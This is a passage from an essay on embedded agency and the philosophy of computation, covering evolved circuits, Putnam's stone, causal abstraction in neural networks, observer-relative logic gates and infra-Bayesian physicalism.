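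Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they were using it as a path to 0 volts. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. These worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Replacing the transistors of a typical successful circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. A computer simulation of the circuits didn't oscillate, even though it included all the expected stray capacitance.

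Bird and Layzell conclude that nobody could get such results in simulation, because the person who writes a simulation has to decide in advance how the environment can affect the circuit. Anyone who lists an entity's input channels has to make the same decision. Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution in which metal threads grew between electrodes, and he rewarded useful growth with more current. He could train it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day, so a list of its inputs made before training would have been out of date afterwards.

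### Counting heat as an output

An obvious response is to add the troublesome effects to the list of outputs. This worked for the thermostat with its sensor in the same case as its processor, and it partly works for the Heating Up game. If the environment receives both the agent's action and its heat, it can calculate the temperature and destroy the prizes at 60 °C. Sprint and Stagger then have different outputs, so they can have different scores.

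The trouble is that an agent can't choose its heat and its action separately. Suppose a machine $m$ gives off an amount of heat $c_m$ for each minute of computing, and a program $p$ computes for $n_p(o)$ minutes after the observations $o$. The machine's two outputs are then

$$\text{action} = p(o), \qquad \text{heat} = c_m\, n_p(o).$$

The same program determines an agent's outputs and its effects outside the output channels, such as heat. In the Legg–Hutter theory, an agent is any function from observations to outputs, so if the theory is enlarged to include heat, one of its agents cracks every box it meets and gives off no heat. That agent would get a very high score, but nobody could build it. A program that already contained the answer to one box could crack that box without giving off heat, but it could not do the same for a box it had never seen.

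The computing a program does to decide how much heat to give off also gives off heat. Suppose a program on the first machine spends 25 minutes comparing its options and concludes that it should keep cool and take one prize. The machine reached 60 °C five minutes earlier, so the program gets nothing. AIXItl has roughly this problem, because it can't consider doing less computing for a few turns.

A participant in the Botworld discussion conceded that people interact with the world only through inputs and outputs if waste heat and patterns in the brain count as outputs. But the participant thought that we have too little control over these for it to be useful to call them outputs. Nobody can decide to have no gravitational pull, or not to melt when dropped into lava. Another participant added that when outputs depend on one another, the agent can produce only a small fraction of the combinations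 that a list of its outputs seems to allow.

Which combinations of action and heat are possible depends on how hard the problem is and how the program tries to solve it. Ordinary constraints on outputs don't require this knowledge. For example, an analyst can rule out a robot rolling forwards and backwards at once without knowing anything about its program. It seems better to treat whole programs as the agent's options, as in the table of Sprint, Stagger and Grab. A Cartesian frame allows this, since its rows can be any options at all. The drawbacks are that the rows are no longer policies and each machine needs its own table.

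It is also unclear where the list of outputs should stop. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, describes three choices that people typically regard as arbitrary when they say that something physical implements an algorithm, one of which is which inputs and outputs to designate. *Embedded Agency* says that agents inside their environment "do not have well-defined i/o channels", partly because a large environment may contain copies of the agent. If the twin in the other cell reasons exactly as the prisoner does, it is hard to say whether the twin's choice belongs on the prisoner's list.

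In the Heating Up game, there is at least a reason to end the list of outputs at heat, because the box's thermometer is its only way of detecting how the agent computes. In the two-cell game, the other robot reads the visitor's code, so the code would also have to count as an output. Two robots with different programs would then always have different outputs, so the policy would no longer be independent of how a robot computes its answer.

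## Whether there is a fact about which algorithm a thing runs

Even if everyone agrees where the blue-shooting robot ends and which of its effects count as outputs, an observer who opens the case will find voltages and charges, not a loop. On Putnam's simple account of implementation, the robot runs the loop if a suitable mapping links those voltages and charges to it. If almost any mapping will do, the robot runs almost every algorithm, and Armstrong's $al_H$ doesn't pick out anything in particular. Arguments for that conclusion are called triviality arguments, and the best known is Putnam's own.

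### A stone that patrols a corridor

Putnam published the argument in 1988, in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out in *From Maps to Metabolism*, he was attacking the view that mental states are computational states, which he had done more than anyone to establish.

Take a machine with two states, rolling ($R$) and scanning ($S$), which it alternates every minute, much as the robot does in a corridor with nothing blue in it. Take also a stone that lies outdoors from noon until 12:06. Putnam's method makes the stone run the machine in four steps:

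1. Write down what the machine does in six minutes, which is $R, S, R, S, R, S$.
2. Record the stone's complete physical state throughout. The sun warms it and nearby bodies pull on it, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same state twice. Call the set of states it passes through in the first minute $p_1$, in the second minute $p_2$, and so on up to $p_6$.
3. Define the stone's "rolling" as being in $p_1$, $p_3$ or $p_5$, and its "scanning" as being in $p_2$, $p_4$ or $p_6$.
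4. Check the result. The stone is in $R$ for the first minute, in $S$ for the second, and so on. The laws of physics carry it from $p_1$ to $p_2$, so its being in $R$ even brings about its being in $S$.

To make the stone run a different two-state machine, one need only change the definitions in step 3.

The stone can't shoot, so it doesn't have the robot's outputs. But Putnam thought that if a thing already has the right inputs and outputs, a similar mapping can give it any internal states we like. He concluded that the computational view of the mind would collapse into behaviourism. There would be a fact about a thing's policy, but whoever wrote the mapping would decide which algorithm with that policy it ran. The blue-shooting robot would also run the program of Wei Dai's grid robot, which plans.

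Step 3 is the suspicious part. Nobody could use the stone to find out what the machine does in the fourth minute, because they would already have to know that to write the mapping.

### What the stone would have done

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only the states the stone actually passed through. The machine follows a rule that would take it from $R$ to $S$ whenever it was in $R$, even on occasions that never arose. If a child had kicked the stone at 12:03, its new state would have been outside all six sets, and the mapping would have assigned it neither $R$ nor $S$. The robot would have fired if it had seen something blue, even on a day when it saw nothing blue, so anyone who claims that the stone runs the robot's loop has to identify what would have happened in the stone in that case. Ma and Kanai (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*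 that a single trajectory fits many descriptions, but a real mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

Chalmers realised that this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the stone contains a clock, which goes on ticking through new states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Let the dial's two positions stand for the machine's two possible starting states. With the dial at 1, the ticks count as $R, S, R, S$, and with the dial at 2, they count as $S, R, S, R$. This mapping gives the right sequence for every possible run of the machine, including the runs that didn't happen, though the stone is no more like a patrol than before. (A machine with inputs needs a more elaborate trick, in which the stone also keeps a record of everything that has happened to it.)

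Chalmers's remedy requires the parts to match as well as the whole. The state of the robot's loop has several components, including the blue threshold and the current colour average. Each component must have its own part in the physical thing, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. The robot meets this requirement. For example, an engineer can raise the number in the threshold's memory cells without changing the colour average, and the robot will then ignore pale blue. The stone does not meet it, because the mapping has to assign every component to the same clock and dial, so nobody can change the threshold without changing everything else.

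### Intervening on a network

Chalmers required the causal relations among the physical parts to mirror the algorithm's rules. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this requirement exact. It describes both the physical system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention changes one or more of these rules, usually by fixing a variable's value.

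Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed model of the physical system and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler model of the algorithm. $\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the list of values that all the variables in $\mathcal{L}$ take after an intervention $i$. A function $\tau$ translates the values in $\mathcal{L}$ into values in $\mathcal{H}$, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions in the same way. The condition is

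$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, intervening on the physical system and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. This is causal abstraction.

Their example is a circuit that checks whether two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The circuit has three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate $B_1$ compares the inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, gate $B_2$ compares $A_3$ and $A_4$, and gate $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

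A small neural network does the same job. It has four inputs, two rows of four units, and one output. The first row subtracts within each pair and replaces negative results with 0:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$

with $h_3$ and $h_4$ doing the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Let $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$, so that each is 1 if its pair differs and 0 if it matches. The second row contains $\max(0, d_1 - d_2)$, $\max(0, d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output $y$ is the sum of the first two of these minus 0.99 times each of the others, or 0 if that would be negative.

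The mapping sets $B_1$ to 1 if $h_1 = h_2$, sets $B_2$ to 1 if $h_3 = h_4$, and sets $C$ to 1 if $y$ is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second row.

Suppose we give both systems the input 1, 1, 1, 0 and then intervene to set $B_1$ to 0. In the network, this means holding $h_1$ at 1 and $h_2$ at 0, the values they would have if the first pair were 1, 0.

| | Circuit: $B_1$, $B_2$, $C$ | Network: first row | Network: second row | $y$ |
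|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| $B_1$ set to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The circuit's answer changes from 0 to 1. The network's output falls from 0.01 to 0, which the mapping also translates as a change from 0 to 1. The condition therefore holds for this intervention and for the others.

However, it holds only for values that the network reaches on some input. If somebody forced $h_1$ to 300 in this example, $y$ would be 1.01 and the network would give the wrong answer. The definition that Geiger and colleagues use here doesn't cover such interventions.

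### Carving up the parts

Someone designed that network by hand so that each gate had its own units, which rarely happens in trained networks. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier studied a network that learned the two-pairs task from examples, and they couldn't find separate groups of units that did the work of $B_1$ and $B_2$. They did find the two gates after rotating the axes, which means using weighted sums of the units as variables instead of the units themselves. This seems harmless, since a surveyor can also describe a field using north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

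Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation*, a reversible rewriting of the variables, before grouping them into parts. On their account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations are permitted, and they leave that open.

Some translations seem much harder to accept. Consider a circuit in which $D_1$ compares the first pair, $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and $C$ copies $D_2$. Nothing in this circuit compares just $A_3$ and $A_4$. But the XNOR of $D_1$ and $D_2$ always equals the value $B_2$ would have had, so a reversible rewriting turns this circuit into the one with three XNOR gates. Interventions become awkward, though. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 1, an engineer has to hold $D_1$ at 1 and also replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that compares only $A_3$ and $A_4$. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many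 people would refuse to call this an implementation of the three-gate algorithm.

### Any network, any algorithm

What happens if every translation is permitted? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm for the task it performs. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
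- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they accept that the second and third sometimes fail.

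The theorem holds because the activations in each layer still determine the input. A translation can therefore recover the input, compute the result of the algorithm's next step, and store it in a separate slot. If someone changes the slot's contents, reversing the translation can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation performs the algorithm's computation, as step 3 did for Putnam's stone.

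This result is harder to dismiss than Putnam's because the mapping meets both of Chalmers's requirements. It covers inputs that didn't occur, and it gives each step of the algorithm its own slot. The conclusion is still much the same. A network with the right policy implements every algorithm that has the same policy and fits inside the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer can learn such translations in practice. They ran a network on one input, replaced the contents of a slot with what it would hold for a different input, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's. The score is the percentage of matches. In one experiment, a small network trained on the two-pairs task, with four numbers describing each item, was right more than 99% of the time. The score for the three-gate algorithm dropped substantially in the network's third layer with linear translations,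 which can only take weighted sums, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear ones.

They then tried an untrained network with random weights. The best non-linear translation scored over 80% on a yes-or-no task where guessing would score about 50%.

They also used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If an experimenter replaces that record with the one from a sentence in which the first-named person gives, the algorithm's answer becomes "Kristi". Under a successful mapping, the matching replacement in the model must make it answer "Kristi" too.

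| Network | Can it do the task? | Score with non-linear translations |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | yes | nearly perfect |
| Small network, untrained | no | over 80% |
| Pythia, untrained | no | 100% |
| Pythia with 31 or 70 million parameters, trained | no | lower than when untrained |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained | yes | nearly perfect |

The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, so the evidence about them is only experimental. In one experiment, a language model with random weights got a perfect score for running an algorithm that tracks who gave what to whom. Only the translation between the network and the algorithm had been trained, so the algorithm must have come from the translation.

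The one failure was an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, which scored about 50% on the two-pairs task with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues think their translations weren't powerful enough, since the network does seem to retain the first item.

### Limits on the mapping

One reply is to permit only simple translations, such as linear ones. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the layer before, so the network can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. The Pythia results offer some support for this reply. The model with 410 million parameters began to master the task at about training step 3,000. The scores of linear translations followed a similar course, whereas a powerful non-linear translation scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear scores therefore seem to reflect what the model had learned, while the non-linear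 score seems to reflect the power of the translation itself.

Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they too may have been computing part of the answer. A ban on non-linear translations would also hide algorithms that really are there. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and no linear translation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but that may be only because most of the research assumes linearity.

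Geiger and colleagues are instead inclined to accept that the strange mappings are implementations, because such a mapping tells an engineer how to control the system, but they deny that every implementation explains what a system does. An explanation should help people predict how the system will behave in cases they haven't observed. Suppose a child can solve the two-pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she has something like $B_2$, which compares any two things she can tell apart, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up and down. If she fails, what she has isn't a general test for sameness.

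The unrestricted mappings do badly by this standard. Sutter and colleagues' translations worked well on new examples of a familiar kind, but one they tested on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training scored low. Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging results for linear translations. In one case, a language model had to judge whether a price was between two numbers, and finding the relevant variables inside it helped researchers predict how well it would do when the price was in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

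This seems the right test for Armstrong's purposes, because his interpreter wants to know what $H$ would do in situations that haven't come up. Putnam's mapping for the stone fails it completely, as it stops at 12:06. But prediction may not single out one algorithm, because two different mappings could predict new cases equally well. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to rule out gerrymandered mappings by another route, a construction called the bridge transform.)

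### Several algorithms at once

Even with sensible mappings, a thing usually runs more than one algorithm, because algorithms come in different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training neural networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a program that uses Adam must also fix details such as the size of each step, so a computer running that program runs all three. Similarly, the hand-built network implements both the three-gate circuit and a coarser algorithm that has $B_1$ but handles the second pair and the final comparison in a single step.

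These descriptions don't compete, any more than a street map competes with a map of the country. They do make it hard to say what "the algorithm" in Armstrong's definition refers to. One might try to repair the definition by treating programs that differ only in trivial ways as the same algorithm. Bubble sort, a procedure for putting a list in order, seems to be one method whether it runs on a Mac or a Lenovo, to use an example from Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*

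Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that this repair can't work in general. It requires an equivalence relation, a rule that puts any two programs in the same group exactly when they express the same algorithm, and they maintain that no suitable rule exists.

Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others illustrates the difficulty. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Another version divides and keeps the remainder, so it goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. A historian of mathematics would probably call both versions Euclid's algorithm. A programmer who has to run it on 1,000,000 and 1 would not, because subtraction takes 999,999 steps and division takes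 one. There are good reasons for both views, but an equivalence relation would have to count the two versions either as the same algorithm or as different ones.

This is awkward for a definition that identifies $H$ with its algorithm, because $H$ would then be several things at once. It matters less for the claim that $H$ *runs* an algorithm, since a robot can run both a loop and a more detailed version of it.

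### An AND gate or an OR gate

The dispute over whether observers create these facts was still going on in 2026. Bishop and Nasuto argue that they do, using an example from earlier work by Spencer and others. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, and behaves like this:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

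Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but it computes OR if 0 volts means "true", because the output is then true when at least one input is. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a device computes always depends partly on how an observer maps its physical states to values.

Ma and Kanai agree that labels such as "true" are arbitrary but deny that everything else is. They distinguish the labels from the choice of system boundary, variables and possible interventions, and from the level of detail at which to analyse the system's causes and effects. Swapping labels changes no prediction, so a label can't be wrong about a system, but a choice of variables can be, because someone can intervene and find that the predicted effects don't occur. Once scientists have a well-tested boundary and set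 of interventions, Ma and Kanai think the system's own responses determine the right level of detail.

They seem to be right about this gate. If an observer can choose independently for each of the three wires which voltage means "true", there are eight labellings, and under them the gate computes eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs. Each of these eight functions is true in either one or three of the four rows of its truth table. XNOR is true in two rows, so no relabelling makes this gate an XNOR gate. Whether the gate is an AND or an OR is a matter of notation, like the minus sign on MacAskill's foreign calculator, but it is a fact about the gate that it isn't an XNOR.

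A gate with three output voltages is more troublesome. Suppose it gives 0 volts if neither input is high, 2.5 volts if one is, and 5 volts if both are. An observer who groups 2.5 volts with 0 will call it an AND gate, and one who groups 2.5 volts with 5 will call it an OR gate, even though both use "true" for high voltages. The observers disagree about which physical states to count as the same, not just about what to call them.

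Ma and Kanai, following Piccinini, answer by looking at how the rest of the mechanism responds to those states. If the gate controls the robot's laser, and the laser stays off at 2.5 volts just as it does at 0, the gate computes AND. If the gate also controls a warning lamp that lights at 2.5 volts, it computes OR for the lamp. So there are two facts about what the gate computes, each relative to a component of the robot and independent of what anybody thinks.

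Bishop and Nasuto reply that a mechanistic account of this kind, however accurate, is still a description. Evolution may explain why a brain contains a certain mechanism, but in their view it favours mechanisms that work and doesn't attach descriptions to them. Alexander Lerchner, whose work they defend, goes further and argues that identifying a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" already labels it. Ma and Kanai answer that identifying a state by what it does under intervention isn't labelling, because the identification can turn out to be false.

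The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ma and Kanai admit that scientists have to supply the boundary and the list of interventions, and that different criteria may select different levels of detail for the same system. Bishop and Nasuto admit in a footnote that fewer functions fit a logical system as it becomes more complex. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the causal organisation itself a computation or to keep that word for the description. Armstrong's interpreter can leave this open, because predicting what $H$ will do requires the causal organisation whatever it is called.

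Another of Bishop and Nasuto's examples also depends on what counts as the computation. A program that plays chess could instead control a strip of coloured lights in an art gallery, with each lamp's colour showing which piece is on one square of the board. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from human practices. That may well be true of what the program is *for*, but an artist could move it from the chessboard to the gallery without changing the procedure it uses to choose moves.

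## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of which programs the universe runs

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned a different result. The theory doesn't start from mappings, whereas Putnam's stone seemed to run any program because somebody could choose a mapping to suit. It is probably the most developed attempt to treat an agent's body as ordinary physics while keeping the agent's program central. The agent knows its own program and has to work out where in the world that program is running.

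### A towel over the camera

Kosoy and Appel wanted to fix a flaw in AIXI and similar agents, whose hypotheses predict observations such as pixel values. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, so a hypothesis also needs *bridge rules* to translate these into what the agent's camera records. These rules are probably more complicated than the laws, which is a problem for a theory that favours simple hypotheses.

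In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of an AI whose camera somebody covers with a towel, so that every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that a fundamental constant of nature changes once all the pixels are black. Physicists would dismiss this, because singling out one camera and one towel in the language of physics would take a very long description. But AIXI describes everything in terms of its pixels, and "all black" is a short description, so AIXI has to take the hypothesis fairly seriously.

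Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to describe the world without mentioning the agent, and then have the agent look for itself in the description. To find itself, the agent needs a way to tell which programs the described world runs.

### Results of programs and states of the world

The theory has two basic sets. The set $\Gamma$ contains every conceivable list of the results of programs. In one list 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. Most of the lists contain mistakes, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't tell which ones. (Programs that never finish get a result too, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.)

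The set $\Phi$ contains the possible states of the physical world, where a state is a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis can use its own $\Phi$, so one may describe the world as a grid of cells and another as quantum fields.

A *hypothesis* specifies which lists can go with which histories. If somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, each list goes with histories in which the display shows that list's answer, whether it is 63 or 42.

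An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian agent would use only one. It doesn't regard any distribution in the set as likelier than the others, and it chooses the action whose worst expected outcome across the set is best. Economists and decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty *Knightian*. The approach suits an agent that is part of the universe and so can't hold a complete model of it.

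### A lamp and a one-bit program

The *bridge transform* adds to a hypothesis the facts about computations that the physical world determines. It represents these facts by the set $\alpha$ of all lists of computation results that the physical world does not rule out.

A simple example is a universe with one program, which returns 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is on or off. Here $\Gamma = \{0, 1\}$. If $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$, nothing in the physical world depends on the program's result, so the program isn't running. If $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$, the physical world determines the result, so the program is running.

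Suppose the hypothesis lists the possible combinations of result and lamp but gives no probabilities. The bridge transform then keeps a triple of result $y$, open results $\alpha$ and lamp state $x$ if $y$ is in $\alpha$ and

$$(y', x) \text{ is a possible combination for every } y' \in \alpha.$$

In other words, if we replace the result with any other result in $\alpha$ and leave the lamp unchanged, the hypothesis must still allow the combination.

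With a *linked* lamp, which lights exactly when the program returns 1, the possible combinations are (0, off) and (1, on). With an *unlinked* lamp, which is always off, they are (0, off) and (1, off). Take the case where the program returns 0 and the lamp is off:

| Open results | Linked lamp | Unlinked lamp |
|---|---|---|
| $\{0, 1\}$: the program isn't running | rejected, because (1, off) is impossible | kept |
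| $\{0\}$: the program is running | kept | kept |

With the linked lamp, the program is definitely running. With the unlinked lamp, it may or may not be.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 0.1 if the program returns 0 and with probability 0.7 if it returns 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 for "on" and 0.3 for "off", or 0.4 in total, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6.

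This doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives each result a probability of one half, and the lamp is unlinked. If the program isn't running, both results are possible, so the test allows us to change every 0 to a 1. That makes 1 certain, but the agent gave it a probability of only one half, so this possibility fails the test. If the program is running, changing a 0 to a 1 produces a result outside $\alpha$, which the test discards. This leaves 1 with probability one half, which the agent's belief allows. So the program counts as running even though the lamp doesn't depend on it, and the same happens with nearly every program.

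An agent with Knightian uncertainty avoids this, because its set of distributions includes one where the result is certainly 1. But asking whether a program is running is useful only if the agent has that uncertainty, because for a sum it already knows, such as 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

The theory handles Putnam's stone quite well. The stone would pass through the same states whatever the blue-shooting robot's loop returned on seeing something blue, so a sensible hypothesis about the stone gives no reason to think that the stone runs the loop. A hypothesis could tie the stone's temperature to the loop's results, but it would be much more complicated, and Kosoy wants agents to start with a bias towards simple hypotheses. The theory also explains what it means to suppose that a function returns something other than what it does return, which functional decision theory left obscure.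 The agent keeps only the part of its belief in which the result is different.

However, the bridge transform starts from a hypothesis, which is something an agent believes. If an agent becomes certain of a program's result, the program counts as running in every world the agent considers possible. Kosoy and Appel admit that this makes running a program look subjective, but reply that the agent is itself part of the physical world, so once it has learned the result, something physical does settle it. Another agent who knew this would have to agree. They offer this only as a possible route to objectivity and haven't proved that different agents would agree in general.

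### Looking for one's own program

An agent's source code is a program that takes the agent's past observations and actions and returns its next action. A computer program can obtain its own code, so Kosoy and Appel assume that their agent has its own source code.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two possible outputs of its program when the input is a red room, "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases under the hypothesis, then the universe runs the agent's program on a red room, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

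Nobody has to specify where the agent's camera is or where its body ends. The blue-shooting robot could find itself by asking whether anything in the world depends on what its loop returns when the input is blue. The agent can more or less ignore any hypothetical world where nothing depends on its program, since its choices would make no difference there. A theory such as evolution can then gain support by explaining how the agent came to exist, whereas AIXI takes its own existence for granted.

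This method can't count copies. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine an AI on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, and finally on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It isn't clear where two copies become one, and Kosoy thinks there is no such thing as the number of copies. If the discarded robot B were still switched on, its camera would show it a scrapheap, so the theory would distinguish it from robot A at work. But two robots with the same loop and the same history would be one agent from the agent's point of view. This comes close to Armstrong's claim that $H$ is its algorithm, although Kosoy and Appel still treat the robots' bodies as separate parts of the physical state.

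Whether the theory identifies an *algorithm* is doubtful, though. One of the conditions Kosoy later proposed for hypotheses is, roughly, that the universe runs both or neither of any two logically equivalent programs. The blue-shooting robot's loop and the grid robot's planner always return the same action, so an agent that knows this can't conclude that only one of them is running. The robots could still differ in their subprograms, since a program that ranks plans might affect the grid robot's memory but nothing in the other robot. But the agent finds itself by the actions its program returns, and those actions define a policy.

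Armstrong's interpreter would have a further difficulty, because nobody has a human's source code. Kosoy points out that an agent needn't know its own code for the theory to apply, as long as whoever is assessing the agent knows that code.

### Heat without an output channel

The theory has a good answer to the objection that an entity has effects unrelated to its algorithm. The robot's weight, its shadow and the heat of its motors are part of the physical state, so they can affect the floor, the air or another machine without being listed as outputs. If the heat depends on how long a program runs, a hypothesis can include that too, because another program could compute the running time.

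A physicalist agent could therefore describe the Heating Up game correctly, which AIXI could not. But it decides what to do by comparing policies, supposing that its program returns one set of actions or another. Sprint and Stagger return the same actions at the same times, so this comparison gives the agent no reason to compute as Stagger does. The theory seems to make heat part of the world but not something the agent can choose.

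It also stops the agent from caring about heat directly. A *loss function* scores how bad an outcome is, and in this theory it can depend only on which computations the universe runs and what they return. Kosoy and Appel chose this because $\Phi$ varies between hypotheses, and an agent with a goal about warm corridors would need new bridge rules to find corridors among quantum fields. An agent can instead want the universe to run a computation that amounts to a warm corridor. A simulation of the corridor would then satisfy the agent as well as the corridor itself, which Kosoy accepts.

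### Training in a sealed room

Kosoy and Appel built in two assumptions that learning seems to require, though they didn't prove that a physicalist agent would learn anything. The agent takes responsibility for an action only if the universe has also run its program on every earlier part of its history, which excludes simulations that start with false memories. It also takes responsibility only where the computer it uses for calculations has given correct answers. Neither assumption would protect the blue-shooting robot if heat changed a digit in its memory.

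Kosoy has since sketched a fuller account of learning. It divides the agent into three parts:

- A *Simulator* runs whatever computations it receives, as thought experiments.
- A *Learner* chooses those computations, studies the results and writes a program.
- A *Controller* then runs that program and deals with the outside world.

Kosoy argues that an agent can't in general learn about the physical world by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. Given enough computing power, it can learn about mathematics this way, "as long as we can ignore side effects of computations". Without that condition, the Learner couldn't experiment freely, because any experiment might do damage.

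Those side effects would include heat. In Soares's game, the Learner could overheat the box and destroy the prizes during training, and the loss would not count against it when its learning was judged. Kosoy defends this with a principle Yudkowsky had used, that a decision problem is fair if it depends only on what an agent decides and not on how. The Heating Up game is unfair by that principle. Kosoy also thinks the neglected effects are unlikely to be dangerous, partly because the Learner cannot observe the outside world during training, and suggests that the agent might later modify itself to be safer.

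So the restriction that Armstrong suggested to the commenter returns as a condition on a guarantee about learning. This is an improvement on calling the game unfair, which doesn't help someone whose computer is in that room. An engineer can check whether a particular computer's heat affects anything important. If it does, the theory can still describe what happens, but it no longer guarantees that the agent will learn well.

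### Programs that nobody may dislike

The best-known objection to the 2021 theory is to its *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never make things worse for the agent if the programs' results stay the same. Filan contrasts a program that is a happy man with one that is a person who wishes not to exist. Most people would want the universe to run the first program and not the second, but a physicalist agent can't have that preference.

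Kosoy gives a simple case with an agent that cares only about two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write $L$ for its loss, with the experiences that occur in brackets. The principle requires

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both}).$$

The agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but it can't prefer having neither to having one. So if it cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome. If it cares about the world as a whole, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, and it can never regret the creation of another world, however miserable.

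The lamps show where this comes from. Suppose the one-bit program is a person in pain, and an agent assigns a loss of 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. With the linked lamp, the program certainly runs, so the loss is 10. With the unlinked lamp, the bridge transform keeps both possibilities and the agent judges by the worse one, so the loss is also 10, and the agent has no reason to prefer the unlinked lamp. If the agent instead wanted the program to run and assigned a loss of 10 when it didn't, the loss would be 0 with the linked lamp and 10 with the unlinked lamp. It would then prefer the linked lamp, so the agent can act on a wish for a program to run, but not on a wish for a program not to run.

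Kosoy and Appel never rule out that a program is running, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal something that depends on the program. As far as the agent knows, structures smaller than quantum fields could encode any number of suffering people. It is reasonable to be uncertain about this, but much less reasonable to let the uncertainty cancel every preference against suffering.

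They considered several responses, including that human beings aren't physicalist agents and that people should simply accept the principle. They also argued that an AI which learned a person's values and then followed this theory would usually do well by that person. It would choose badly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they suggested that it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. This is somewhat reassuring about how such an AI would behave, but it doesn't help the theory describe what people want. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection and knew of no solution that didn't require accepting something philosophically strange.

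### Assuming that a program isn't running

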